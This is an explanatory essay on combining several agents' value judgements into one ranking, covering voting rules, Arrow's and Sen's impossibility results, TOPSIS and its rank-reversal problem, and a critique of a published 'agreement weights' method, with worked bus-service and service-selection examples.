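# Combining many agents' value judgements into one ranking of actions

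## What is being combined, and why there is no neutral way to do it

Aggregating values means combining several agents' judgements about the same options into one ranking that the group can act on. A council that weighs residents' views on a budget faces this problem, and so does a company that trains a chatbot on the opinions of thousands of people. The problem belongs to social choice theory, the study of how groups can turn individual opinions into collective decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the field to Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in the eighteenth century, and its modern form to Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black in the twentieth.

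An agent is anyone or anything whose judgements are being combined, such as a person, a group, a country or a computer program. An action is one of the options being ranked, such as a policy or a service (many papers say "alternative"). A value is a standard for judging actions, such as fairness. An assessment is an agent's statement of how far one action promotes or demotes one value. All of an agent's assessments together make up its value interpretation (some papers say "grounding"), because they show what each value means to that agent in practice. An agent's value priorities are the relative importance it gives to each value. Its value interpretation and value priorities together form its value system.

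Suppose a town has money for one improvement to its buses and wants to rank three possible actions: cheaper fares for every passenger (A), electric buses on the existing routes (B), and a new route to an estate that has no service (C). Each of three agents marks every action out of 10 for fairness and for sustainability, and states its priorities as two weights that add up to 1. The table gives the fairness mark, the sustainability mark and, in brackets, the weighted score.

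| Agent | Weights: fairness / sustainability | A: cheaper fares | B: electric buses | C: new route | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 / 0.3 | 9 / 2 (6.9) | 6 / 8 (6.6) | 3 / 6 (3.9) | A, B, C |
| 2 | 0.3 / 0.7 | 9 / 2 (4.1) | 6 / 8 (7.4) | 3 / 6 (5.1) | B, C, A |
| 3 | 0.7 / 0.3 | 6 / 2 (4.8) | 2 / 8 (3.8) | 9 / 6 (8.1) | C, A, B |

One agent's marks, set out with a row for each action and a column for each value, form a decision matrix.

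Agents 1 and 2 agree about every mark. Their rankings differ only because agent 1 cares more about fairness and agent 2 more about sustainability. Agent 3 has the same priorities as agent 1 and agrees with both other agents about sustainability. But it takes fairness to mean helping the people with the worst service, while the other two take it to mean treating all passengers equally. That difference alone moves the new route from last place to first.

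Agent 3's kind of disagreement is easy to miss because everyone uses the same word. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) notes that people can agree that fairness matters and still differ on whether it concerns only procedures or also who gains and who loses. He cites Jobin and colleagues, who analysed 84 documents on AI ethics and found that they converged on five principles but differed substantially over what those principles meant.

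The town could combine three things. It could combine the agents' priorities. Their average weights are 0.57 for fairness and 0.43 for sustainability, but weights can't rank the actions without marks. These weights give B, A, C with the marks of agents 1 and 2, and C, B, A with agent 3's. It could combine the agents' interpretations by averaging their marks. Agent 1's weights then give A, B, C, while agent 2's give B, C, A. (Averaging both weights and marks gives B, C, A, with C ahead of A by 5.43 to 5.40.) Or it could leave the values alone and combine only the final rankings, which here produces no winner.

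The arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one of these over the others. Some people will object to averaging the fairness marks, because the average corresponds to a notion of fairness that none of the three agents holds. Others will object more to a method that ignores why the agents ranked as they did.

### Rules for combining rankings

A simpler case shows how the standard rules work. Two agents rank A, B, C and a third ranks B, C, A.

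Pairwise majority compares the actions two at a time. A beats B by two votes to one, A beats C by two to one, and B beats C unanimously, so the group's order is A, B, C.

Under the Borda count, an action earns a point for every action that an agent places below it. A collects 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 points, B collects 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, and C collects 1, so the majority's favourite, A, only ties with B. If five agents split three to two between the same two rankings, B wins by 7 points to 6 although a majority prefers A to B. The minority puts A last, which lowers A's score more than placing it just below B would. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the Borda winner as a compromise, a broadly acceptable option rather than one backed by a narrow majority. They also record the classic complaint that the rule rewards bland options over distinctive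 ones that draw both strong support and strong opposition. Borda and Condorcet began the argument over which kind of winner is the right one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* presents an election with good arguments for two different candidates.

The Kemeny rule selects the order with the smallest total distance from the agents' orders, where the distance between two orders is the number of pairs they rank in opposite ways. The order A, B, C is at distance 0 from each of the first two agents' orders and 2 from the third's, for a total of 2. The order B, A, C has a total of 3, and the other four orders have totals from 4 to 7, so A, B, C wins. Nisarg Shah, in lecture slides for a computer science course at the University of Toronto, describes this as minimising the agents' total "unhappiness". He adds that if one action beats every other by majority, it is always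 the Kemeny winner. The Borda count does not guarantee this.

Kendall's tau expresses the same distance as a degree of agreement. It is the number of pairs on which two orders agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical orders have a tau of 1 and reversed orders have a tau of -1. The orders A, B, C and B, C, A agree only that B is above C, so their tau is (1 - 2)/3, or about -0.33. The Kemeny order has the highest average tau, here 0.56.

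Which ranking is "closest" also depends on how the distances are combined. A, B, C matches two agents' rankings exactly and is two swaps away from the third's, which gives it the smallest total distance. B, A, C is one swap away from every agent's ranking, so a rule that minimised the largest distance would choose it instead.

### The majority cycle

The three rankings in the bus example were A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Agents 1 and 3 prefer A to B, and agents 1 and 2 prefer B to C. A group ranking that followed these two majorities would put A above C, but agents 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever action the town picks, two of the three agents would prefer the same alternative.

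Condorcet published this paradox in 1785. A council that votes in rounds will still get a winner, but whoever sets the order of the votes decides which option wins. If the first vote is between cheaper fares and electric buses, and the winner then faces the new route, the new route wins. If the first vote is between electric buses and the new route, cheaper fares win, and if it is between the new route and cheaper fares, electric buses win.

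The other rules do not resolve this case either. Every action gets 3 Borda points, so all the actions tie. Under the Kemeny rule, each agent's own ranking has a total distance of 4 and every other order has 5, so the agents' three rankings tie.

Ties are rarer in larger groups, but the rules then resolve the circle in different ways. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives a profile (a list of everyone's rankings) of 23 voters for which three well-known methods pick three different winners. Four voters rank the actions A, B, C; four A, C, B; nine B, C, A; four C, A, B; and two C, B, A. The Borda count puts C first, with 25 points to 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff, which eliminates the action with the fewest first places and then counts again, puts A first. Ranked pairs puts B first, because here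 it discards the narrowest majority (A over B, 12 to 11) and keeps the other two.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow, who was still a graduate student, stopped testing rules one at a time. He wrote down what one might want from any rule that turns individual rankings into a group ranking, and then worked out which rules have all of it. In the form now standard, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out, there are five conditions:

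- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every combination of rankings that the agents might turn out to have.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every agent strictly prefers one action to another, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single agent whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others prefer.
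- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's order of two actions depends only on how the agents order those two, and not on where they place any third.

Arrow proved that with more than two actions, no rule meets all five conditions, so any method that uses only rankings fails at least one of them.

Restricting the domain, where possible, is the gentlest way out. If the agents' rankings share enough structure, such as when everyone judges the actions along one line from cheap to expensive, majority cycles need not arise. Without such a restriction, pairwise majority violates social ordering, as the bus example shows. A weaker version of that condition requires only the group's strict preferences, not its indifference, to be consistent. Allan Gibbard showed that the rules this makes possible are all oligarchies, in which some set of agents gets its way when unanimous and each of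 its members can block any strict preference of the group.

Few people want to give up weak Pareto, although Sen argued that together with an unrestricted domain it conflicts with leaving each person a private sphere in which that person's own preferences prevail. Giving up non-dictatorship means letting one agent's ranking stand for everybody's. (The condition is wider than its name. A committee member who always copies a neighbour, and so always ends up in the majority, is a "dictator" in Arrow's sense without having any power.)

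That leaves independence, which the Borda count, the Kemeny rule and most other practical methods drop. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of the Borda count, one agent ranks A, B, C, D and two rank B, A, C, D, with points running from four for first place to one for last. B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first agent then moves B from second place to last, B falls to 9 points and A wins, even though no agent has changed their mind about whether A is better than B.

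The example also shows why some theorists defend independence. The first agent may have moved B down purely as a tactic. When critics raised this problem, Borda reportedly replied that his scheme was for honest people. Iain McLean argues that without independence "gross manipulability" follows, but Gerry Mackie objects that the case for independence relies too heavily on the word "irrelevant". His example is the American election of 2000, where independence would exclude what voters thought of Ralph Nader from any comparison of Al Gore with George W. Bush, although Nader was on the ballot. Mackie seems right that information about a third option can be relevant in the ordinary sense. Conitzer and colleagues read the literature as showing that, in general, a method based on rankings has to weaken independence to avoid dictators, oligarchs and vetoes.

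### Why scores help only if they are comparable

Arrow's rules take rankings as their input, and marks contain more information than rankings. An agent who gives two actions 9 and 8 ranks them the same way as one who gives them 9 and 2, but has a rather different opinion of them. With an odd number of agents, ordering the actions by their median mark satisfies all five conditions once they are rewritten for marks. This method drops only Arrow's restriction to rankings, which he imposed because he thought it senseless to add one person's utility to another's.

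The median can also be less vulnerable to tactical scoring than the average. Conitzer and colleagues imagine an evaluator who thinks an answer deserves 3 and expects two others to give it 6. An honest 3 makes the average 5, and a tactical 0 lowers it to 4, closer to what the evaluator wants, but the median is 6 in both cases.

But Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who developed a refined version of median grading, insist that the agents must share a common language of grades. If agents may have very different thresholds for the same grade, the grades carry no more information than rankings, and an impossibility result similar to Arrow's applies again.

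Sen had found the corresponding result for numerical utilities in 1970, and the bus example shows how it works. Adding up the agents' weighted scores gives 15.8 for A, 17.8 for B and 17.1 for C, so the electric buses win. Now suppose that each of agent 3's points stands for twice as strong a feeling as one of agent 1's. Doubling agent 3's scores changes the totals to 20.6, 21.6 and 25.2, so the new route wins, even though agent 3's ranking and the proportions between agent 3's scores are the same as before. If there is no fact about how many of agent 1's points one of agent 3's is worth, then both sets of numbers describe the same opinions, and a rule should return the same ranking for both, which addition fails to do. Sen proved that rules whose ranking stays the same however each agent's numbers are separately rescaled run into an impossibility much like Arrow's, so strength of preference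 doesn't help unless it can be compared between agents.

Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider richer and comparable information the most promising way out of Arrow's theorem. They may well be right, but somebody has to supply the comparison. Giving every agent the same ten-point scale does not make one agent's 9 equal to another's, yet any method that averages agents' assessments, or adds up the distances between them, treats the two as equal.

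### Who counts, and who picks the rule

Gabriel, following Baum, has a more basic doubt, which is that social choice procedures seem unable to settle whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to put them together (aggregation). The town would have to answer all of these questions before it could fill in the table. It would have to decide, for example, whether the residents of the estate count as an agent although they are not yet passengers, and whether the marks should come from a survey or from what people do when fares change. A vote on these questions would itself need a list of voters and a voting rule, so Gabriel sees the prospect of a regress. He thinks that public discussion can test rival proposals, and he agrees with Sen that no perfect system is likely, but he does not conclude that voting is pointless.

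Conitzer and colleagues' paper contains a reply to Gabriel on aggregation, though it does not answer him by name. Developers who train language models on many people's judgements usually fit a single scoring function to everyone's feedback at once. If the people disagree, they argue, this already amounts to "a rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation". Halpern and colleagues have since set out which voting rule these developers are using, even if unknowingly. Under idealised conditions, the scores put the answers in Borda order. Conitzer and colleagues would rather make aggregation a separate step, with a rule that people can name, inspect and dispute.

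This reply seems convincing on aggregation, since a town that averages the marks has also picked a rule, along with its assumptions about comparability. On measurement, the paper gives criteria but no answer. Feedback should be natural to give, informative about people's values and usable in training, and different formats may lead to systems that behave differently. The paper helps least with standing. Conitzer and colleagues assume a population of stakeholders, the people whom the system will affect, and then discuss how to draw a representative sample from it or let it elect delegates. They add that others may have to speak for small children and animals. They leave people to decide beforehand who counts as affected, so the families on the estate have a say about the buses only if somebody includes them before the marking starts.

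## Ranking three services with TOPSIS

TOPSIS (Technique for Order of Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution) ranks actions using one decision matrix and one set of weights. Hwang and Yoon introduced it in 1981, and it remains one of the best-known methods for comparing options on several conflicting standards. It compares each action with two others that usually do not exist. The ideal action has the best mark that any action earns for each value, and the anti-ideal action has the worst. A real action ranks high if it is close to the ideal and far from the anti-ideal.

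López-García (2024), in *A Proposal for Selecting the Most Value-Aligned Preferences in Decision-Making*, illustrates the method with three invented services. Each service has a score from 1 to 5 on each of five values. High scores are good for the first three values and bad for the other two, cost and time.

| Service | Accountability | Sustainability | Environment | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
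| S1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| S2 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| S3 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

### The calculation

1. Normalise each column, so that values with different units become comparable. Each mark x becomes r = x / √(Σx²), where the sum runs down the column. For accountability the divisor is √(25 + 16 + 9) = 7.07, and the marks 5, 4 and 3 become 0.707, 0.566 and 0.424.
2. Multiply each column by the weight of its value: v = w × r. With equal weights of 0.2, the accountability column becomes 0.141, 0.113 and 0.085.
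3. Take the best entry in each column, v+, and the worst, v-. The best entries form the ideal service, which here corresponds to marks of (5, 5, 5, 1, 1). The worst form the anti-ideal, (3, 2, 1, 4, 4).
4. Measure each service's straight-line distance to both: D+ = √Σ(v − v+)² and D- = √Σ(v − v-)², where the sums now run across the five values.
5. Compute the closeness R = D- / (D+ + D-), which is 1 for the ideal and 0 for the anti-ideal.
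6. Rank the services from the highest closeness to the lowest.

(The formula printed in López-García's paper runs the sum in step 1 along the row instead, which would make a service's normalised accountability depend on its cost. The scores that the paper reports fit the column version.)

With equal weights, S1 matches the ideal on accountability and time but falls short by 0.104 on sustainability, 0.068 on environment and 0.131 on cost. Its distance from the ideal, D+, is the square root of the summed squares of these gaps, 0.181. Its distance from the anti-ideal is 0.147, so its closeness is 0.147 / (0.181 + 0.147), or about 0.449. S2 is 0.134 from the ideal and 0.194 from the anti-ideal, with a closeness of 0.593. For S3, the distances are 0.193 and 0.136, and the closeness is 0.414. The ranking by closeness is S2, S1, S3.

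### Three stakeholders, three winners

López-García then brings in three stakeholders, who agree on every mark in the table and differ only in their weights.

| Stakeholder | Accountability | Sustainability | Environment | Cost | Time | Closeness of S1 / S2 / S3 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1849 | 0.1178 | 0.1735 | 0.1899 | 0.3339 | 0.584 / 0.557 / 0.302 | S1, S2, S3 |
| B | 0.1831 | 0.1167 | 0.3306 | 0.1880 | 0.1815 | 0.479 / 0.727 / 0.285 | S2, S1, S3 |
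| C | 0.1082 | 0.3443 | 0.1738 | 0.1902 | 0.1836 | 0.359 / 0.475 / 0.541 | S3, S2, S1 |

Each stakeholder ranks a different service first because, in the story, each has a service to promote and picks weights that show it at its best, within limits that all three have accepted. A puts a third of the weight on time, where S1 is fastest. B puts a third on environment, where S2 does best, and C puts a third on sustainability, where S3 does best. These weights are therefore closer to advocacy than to sincere priorities, and any exaggeration in them carries over into the result when they are combined.

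TOPSIS also amplifies such exaggeration, because step 4 squares the weights. A's weight for time is less than three times that for sustainability, but the same normalised gap adds eight times as much to the squared distance for time as for sustainability. A stakeholder who reads the weights as shares of influence will misjudge their effect.

### From one agent to many

A group can use TOPSIS in two ways. It can merge the agents' inputs by averaging their weights (and their marks, if those differ), then run the calculation once. Or it can run the calculation separately for each agent and merge the results, either by averaging the closeness scores or by applying a voting rule to the rankings. Shih, Shyur and Lee (2007), in *An extension of TOPSIS for group decision making*, also offer several options for the normalisation, the distance measure and the type of mean, so "group TOPSIS" covers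 a family of procedures that may produce different rankings.

For stakeholders A, B and C they do agree:

| Method | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the weights, then run TOPSIS | 0.480 | 0.596 | 0.378 |
| Run TOPSIS three times, then average the closeness | 0.474 | 0.586 | 0.376 |
| Run TOPSIS three times, then count Borda points | 3 | 4 | 2 |

S2 wins each time, since B puts it first and nobody puts it last. If B is replaced by someone with exactly A's weights, two of the three stakeholders rank S1 first, and S1 wins the Borda count by 4 points to 3 for S2. S2 still wins if we average the weights, by 0.544 to 0.517, or the closeness scores, by 0.530 to 0.509. The two stakeholders with A's weights prefer S1 by only 0.027 each, while C prefers S2 by 0.116, so C's wider margin outweighs the majority's preference in the averages.

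Whether they should depends on the comparability problem that Sen identified. This problem affects averaged weights as well as averaged marks, because averaging weights assumes that all the agents divide importance among the criteria on a common scale, and it gives no extra influence to an agent who cares more about the whole decision.

Averaging closeness makes the strong assumption that the gap between anti-ideal and ideal is equally important for every agent. Every score lies between 0 and 1, but 0 and 1 stand for each agent's own anti-ideal and ideal. Suppose two agents judge two actions by a single value. One gives them marks of 5 and 1, the other 5 and 4.9. For both agents, TOPSIS returns a closeness of 1 for the better action and 0 for the worse one, so an agent who sees almost no difference has as much influence as one who sees a large difference.

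Merging only the rankings avoids all these comparisons, but it brings the group back to Arrow's theorem.

### When a losing service changes the winner

Stakeholder A ranks S1 above S2, by 0.584 to 0.557. Suppose we add a fourth service with marks of (3, 2, 1, 1, 5). It is no better than S2 on any value and worse on accountability, environment and time, so there is no reason to choose it over S2. TOPSIS ranks it last, with a closeness of 0.343. But S2 now scores 0.632 and S1 scores 0.579, so A's favourite changes from S1 to S2 even though A's weights and marks for the original services have not changed.

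Specialists call this rank reversal. It can happen because steps 1 and 3 both use the whole set of actions. The new service's 5 for time raises the divisor of that column from 5.10 to 7.14, which shrinks every difference in time, the criterion on which S1 has its advantage. The new service also makes the anti-ideal slower. Here the normalisation causes the reversal, because the new divisors alone are enough to put S2 ahead. If only the anti-ideal changed, S1 would stay ahead by 0.645 to 0.596.

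Removing an action can have the same effect. In *TOPSIS-RAD*, Costa, Lima and colleagues (2026) publish a matrix of ten actions with equally weighted marks for performance, quality, sustainability and maturity. They normalise by a different formula, (x − min) / (max − min), which rescales each column to run from 0 to 1. A5 comes first with 0.712, A4 second with 0.637, A7 third with 0.618 and A8 last with 0.281. Deleting A8 and repeating the calculation leaves A5 first but puts A7 ahead of A4, by 0.490 to 0.487. A8 had the lowest mark for maturity, 41, and without it the lowest is 70. The column's range therefore falls from 77 points to 48, and A7's 15-point lead over A4 in maturity counts for much more. A4's smaller lead in quality also counts for more, but not by enough to keep A4 in second place.

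Shyur and Shih (2024), in *Resolving Rank Reversal in TOPSIS*, describe rank reversal as a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025), which covers another ranking method, the analytic hierarchy process, attributes to Ray the version of this condition that critics usually mean, in which the preference between two options should not depend on whether a third is present. Arrow's version is slightly different because it keeps the set of options fixed and varies what the agents think of them.

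TOPSIS also violates the natural counterpart of Arrow's condition. If the fourth service had been on the list from the start, with a cost of 4 and a time of 1, S1 would lead S2 by 0.624 to 0.534. Changing only the fourth service's marks, to a cost of 1 and a time of 5, produces the reversal described above.

Mackie's defence of letting third options count is harder to make here. The marks already had a scale from 1 to 5, so A learns nothing new about S1 or S2 from seeing a slow service. Adding the fourth service also changes the result for the group of two A's and C. All three now rank S2 above S1, and S2 replaces S1 as the majority's choice. Whoever draws up the shortlist could therefore change the group's choice by adding a service, without changing anyone's priorities.

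Switching to another method may not prevent rank reversals. *On rank reversal in decision analysis* (Wang and Luo, 2009) found them in the Borda count and in simple additive weighting too. Their practical impact is less certain, and Shyur and Shih complain that many studies leave it unclear by relying on simulations or simple, fabricated examples, such as the fourth service here. They also note that reversals are less pronounced in TOPSIS than in the analytic hierarchy process.

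### Repairs, and what they cost

Most proposed repairs replace the extremes found in the data with limits that stay the same when actions are added or removed. *On rank reversal and TOPSIS method* (García-Cascales and Lamata, 2012) modifies Hwang and Yoon's algorithm to do this. According to Costa and colleagues, the modified version divides each column by its maximum and adds a fictitious best action and a fictitious worst one to keep the extremes fixed. *Ingenious Solution for the Rank Reversal Problem of TOPSIS Method* (Yang, 2020) uses the highest and lowest historical values. In R-TOPSIS, as set out in *A Robust Sustainability Assessment Methodology for Aircraft Parts* (2024), the user sets a minimum and a maximum for each value in advance, and the method uses these limits for both the normalisation and the ideal points.

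R-TOPSIS suits the three services well because the marking scale already has limits of 1 and 5. With these limits and A's weights, S1 scores 0.677, S2 0.635 and S3 0.409. Adding or removing the fourth service doesn't change these scores, since each one now depends only on the service's own marks, the weights and the limits.

Many values have no natural limits, however. Costa and colleagues ask what should happen when a new action falls outside the chosen range. The user can reject it, or move the limits and risk another reversal. A theoretically correct range may also be unhelpful. They give the example of a 0 to 100 grading scale where observed grades run from 15 to 40 and people consider 35 high.

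In the paper's own method, the decision-maker sets a minimum acceptable level and a desired level for each value. An action that falls below a minimum is removed before normalisation, and performance above the desired level earns no extra credit. These levels protect the ranking against actions added later. When the method is applied to the paper's ten actions with a minimum of 20 for every value, A8 drops out and A7 rises from third place to first, with a score of 0.731 to A4's 0.727. A5, the original winner, falls to third.

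Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues, in *The SPOTIS Rank Reversal Free Method for Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Support*, go further and drop the anti-ideal. In SPOTIS, the user fixes the ideal and the limits of each criterion in advance, and actions are ranked by their weighted average distance from that ideal. Dezert and colleagues compare SPOTIS with TOPSIS on four small cars, judged by price, fuel consumption, carbon dioxide emissions, tank volume and boot volume, with weights of 5/17, 4/17, 4/17, 1/17 and 3/17. TOPSIS ranks an Opel Corsa first, although it is the worst of the four on price, consumption and emissions, the three most important criteria. SPOTIS ranks it last and a Toyota Yaris first, which Dezert and colleagues consider the only rational choice.

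The Opel narrowly wins under TOPSIS, 0.509 to 0.491, again because of the normalisation. The four prices are all about 15,000 euros and differ by at most 490, while boot volumes range from 737 to 1,120 litres. After normalisation and weighting, the range in boot volume is nearly eight times the range in price, even though price has the larger weight.

SPOTIS avoids this by using set limits, which for price are 14,000 and 16,000 euros. But other limits would be just as easy to defend. With limits of 10,000 to 20,000 euros for price, 0 to 10 for fuel consumption and 0 to 200 for emissions, and everything else unchanged, the Opel comes first under SPOTIS too, with a distance of 0.515 against the Toyota's 0.560. Dezert and colleagues know of no general rule for choosing limits. They recommend asking experts and then testing how much the result depends on the limits chosen. They don't consider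 this freedom of choice a serious problem, because people usually have a good idea of the physical range. For the cars, at least, that seems too relaxed. When several agents disagree, they may also disagree about the limits, which affect the ranking in much the same way as the weights.

Other repairs keep the limits and change the formulas. *A VIKOR and TOPSIS focused reanalysis of the MADM methods* (2020) proposes a logarithmic normalisation and reports no reversals in its two examples, which are too few to rule them out elsewhere. Senouci and colleagues also reported a reversal rate of zero in simulations of their modified TOPSIS, but Shyur and Shih argue that reversals can still occur in that case. They also compared ways of measuring distance. The straight-line distance produced fewer reversals than adding up the gaps, but did not necessarily eliminate them. The Chebyshev distance, which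 uses only the largest gap, gave robust rankings but missed finer differences across the values.

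## Agreement weights: one set of priorities for stakeholders who disagree

Stakeholders A, B and C agreed on the marks for the three services but got three different winners, because TOPSIS needs exact weights and each stakeholder chose different ones. López-García proposes that they agree only on a lowest and a highest permitted weight for each value. In the example, these limits are 0.10 and 0.35 for all five values, so that no value can be ignored or dominate the decision. A computer then uses the limits and the marks to calculate one weight vector for the whole group, called the agreement weights.

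The calculation has two stages. The first, unweighted TOPSIS, gives each service a range of scores instead of a single score. The second searches for one set of weights that gives each service a chosen score from its range.

### Unweighted TOPSIS

Liern and Pérez-Gladish (2020), in *Multiple criteria ranking method based on functional proximity index*, developed the first stage for people who cannot or will not fix exact weights. Published rankings can be very sensitive to their weights, and weights that rest on someone's judgement are hard to defend in public. So they treat an action's closeness to the ideal as a function of the weights and find the lowest and highest values it can take.

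1. Normalise the marks and find the ideal and anti-ideal actions as in ordinary TOPSIS, but leave the weights out for now.
2. Set a lower limit l and an upper limit u for the weight of each value. A weight vector is permitted if every weight lies within its limits and the weights add up to 1.
3. For each action, search the permitted vectors for the one that gives the lowest closeness, R(low), and the one that gives the highest, R(high).
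4. Mix the two into one score, (1 − λ) × R(low) + λ × R(high), where λ is a number from 0 to 1.
5. Rank the actions by their mixed scores.

Setting λ to 0 means judging every action by its worst case, and setting it to 1 means judging every action by its best. Liern and Pérez-Gladish use a pair of constants instead of λ, and set them equal because they have no reason to favour either case. This is equivalent to λ = 0.5, which also matches the scores López-García reports for the three services. The table lists the weights in the order accountability, sustainability, environment, cost, time.

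| Service | Lowest closeness | Weights that give it | Highest closeness | Weights that give it | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.199 | 0.10, 0.35, 0.10, 0.35, 0.10 | 0.719 | 0.35, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.35 | 0.459 |
| S2 | 0.339 | 0.10, 0.35, 0.10, 0.10, 0.35 | 0.832 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.35, 0.35, 0.10 | 0.585 |
| S3 | 0.177 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.35, 0.10, 0.35 | 0.663 | 0.10, 0.35, 0.10, 0.35, 0.10 | 0.420 |

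The services rank S2, S1, S3 by midpoint. The choice of λ does not change this order, because S2 ranks first on both worst case and best case, and S1 ranks second on both.

The ranges separate the services much less clearly than the midpoints do. All three ranges include every score from 0.339 to 0.663, and any of the services can come first within the permitted limits, because each does so under some stakeholder's own weights. Ranking by midpoint uses only the two extreme weight vectors for each service, so a service that scores badly under nearly all permitted weights and very well under a few could still have a decent midpoint.

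### Fitting a single set of weights

Unweighted TOPSIS gives the group a ranking but no common priorities. S1's highest score comes from a weight of 0.35 on time and S2's from a weight of 0.10, so nobody can tell how much the final ranking depends on speed. López-García therefore looks for a single permitted weight vector w whose ordinary TOPSIS scores R(w) are closest to the mixed scores by least squares, minimising the sum over the services of (mixed score − R(w))².

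The resulting agreement weights are 0.2106 for accountability, 0.1854 for sustainability, 0.1644 for environment, 0.2179 for cost and 0.2216 for time. With these weights, ordinary TOPSIS gives closeness values of 0.4591 for S1, 0.5853 for S2 and 0.4198 for S3. The sum of squared errors is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, and the order is again S2, S1, S3.

López-García concludes that the stakeholders' underlying values lean towards the social side, because the three social values (accountability, sustainability and environment) have a combined weight of 0.5604 against 0.4396 for the two economic values (cost and time), although the economic values weigh more individually. López-García also concludes that the weights are less biased than those of any stakeholder, since they are all fairly close to 0.2, and that the agents have reached the most value-aligned solution "considering their individual preferences".

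### The stakeholders' weights play no part

On a plain reading of the algorithm, the last of these claims is false. The algorithm takes two inputs, the decision matrix and the limits, and neither includes the weights that A, B and C chose. Those weights only illustrate why the group needs help.

If B and C adopted A's exact weights, all three stakeholders would rank S1 first, but with the same marks and limits the method would still return S2, S1, S3. As a rule for combining the stakeholders' rankings, the method therefore violates weak Pareto, the least controversial of Arrow's conditions. If the three noticed that they agreed, they could narrow the limits to permit only A's weights, which would turn the method into ordinary TOPSIS, but the procedure does not prompt them to do this.

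The agreement weights also sit oddly beside the priorities they are meant to reconcile.

| | Accountability | Sustainability | Environment | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest weight from any stakeholder | 0.1082 | 0.1167 | 0.1735 | 0.1880 | 0.1815 |
| Highest weight from any stakeholder | 0.1849 | 0.3443 | 0.3306 | 0.1902 | 0.3339 |
| Stakeholders' average | 0.1587 | 0.1929 | 0.2260 | 0.1894 | 0.2330 |
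| Agreement weight | 0.2106 | 0.1854 | 0.1644 | 0.2179 | 0.2216 |

The agreement weights for accountability and cost are higher than any of the three stakeholders wanted, and the weight for environment is lower than any of them wanted. Nobody traded one value against another, though such a trade might have led to these weights in a negotiated compromise.

Leaving out the stated weights has some merit. A, B and C chose theirs to promote their own services, and under this method they gain nothing by exaggerating within the limits. They would do better to bargain over the limits. If A persuaded the others that time deserves a weight of at least 0.25, and everything else stayed the same, the midpoints would become 0.548 for S1, 0.525 for S2 and 0.360 for S3, and A's service would win.

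Setting each value's limits at the lowest and highest weights that any stakeholder gave it would make the result depend on the stakeholders' priorities again. The midpoints would then be about 0.47 for S1, 0.60 for S2 and 0.41 for S3, in the same order as before. However, only the extreme weights would affect the limits, so the stakeholder with the most lopsided weights would have the most influence over them.

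### Why the fit is almost perfect

An error of one in ten million is unsurprising given the number of unknowns. The five weights must add up to 1, so choosing four of them fixes the fifth. This leaves the computer four free numbers to match three scores. Unless the limits prevent it, the computer should be able to match them exactly, usually in more than one way.

Another set of weights also lies within the limits: 0.3448 for accountability, 0.1843 for sustainability, 0.1620 for environment, 0.1771 for cost and 0.1318 for time. These weights reproduce each of the three mixed scores to within 0.0001, slightly closer than the published weights do, but they give the group quite different priorities. Accountability is by far the most important value and time the least important, whereas time comes first in the published weights. The social values have a combined weight of 0.69 instead of 0.56.

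This matters because López-García suggests reusing the agreement weights in later decisions. Suppose two new services have equal marks for sustainability, environment and cost. The first has a 5 for both accountability and time, and the second has a 3 for both, so the first is more accountable but slower. The second service ranks higher under the published weights, by 0.513 to 0.487, but the first ranks higher under the other set, by 0.723 to 0.277. The original three services give no reason to prefer either set.

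With thirty services and five values, a small error would be harder to achieve and more informative. It would show that a single run of TOPSIS can closely reproduce the midpoints given the marks and the limits, but it would not be evidence that anybody accepts the weights. López-García also notes that the fitted weights may rank the actions differently from unweighted TOPSIS.

The published weights also add little to what equal weights would give. Without any optimisation, a weight of 0.2 on each value produces scores of 0.449, 0.593 and 0.414 and the same order. This is not very surprising, because the five values have the same limits and the calculation uses no other information about their importance. The comparison also undermines the claim about social values. Three of the five values are social, so equal weights would put 0.60 on them, and the fitted 0.5604 is a small shift towards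 cost and time. If the table had split cost into two columns, equal weights would have put 0.50 on each side, and the social values would have had no lead. Closeness to equal weights is therefore doubtful evidence that the weights are unbiased, because it depends on how somebody drew up the list of values.

### A simple vote gives the same order

López-García calls the stakeholders' disagreement indeterminate, with no preferred service. That is true of their first choices, where each service has one vote, but not of their full rankings, which are S1, S2, S3 for A; S2, S1, S3 for B; and S3, S2, S1 for C.

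B and C prefer S2 to S1, and A and B prefer both S2 and S1 to S3. Pairwise majority therefore gives the order S2, S1, S3, with no cycle. The Borda count gives the same order, with four points for S2, three for S1 and two for S3. Both methods are simple enough to do by hand, and both use the stakeholders' stated preferences.

Averaging the three weight vectors, or the three sets of closeness scores, also gave this order. Because every method gives the same order here, the example can't show that one handles conflict better than the others. The variant with two copies of A and one of C is more informative, because voting gives S1 and averaging gives S2. The agreement weights also give S2, but they would do so whatever the stakeholders felt.

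Voting also has a weakness, since the majorities could form a cycle if the rankings were different. The agreement weights can never produce a cycle, but only because they don't use the rankings.

### What the ranges can show

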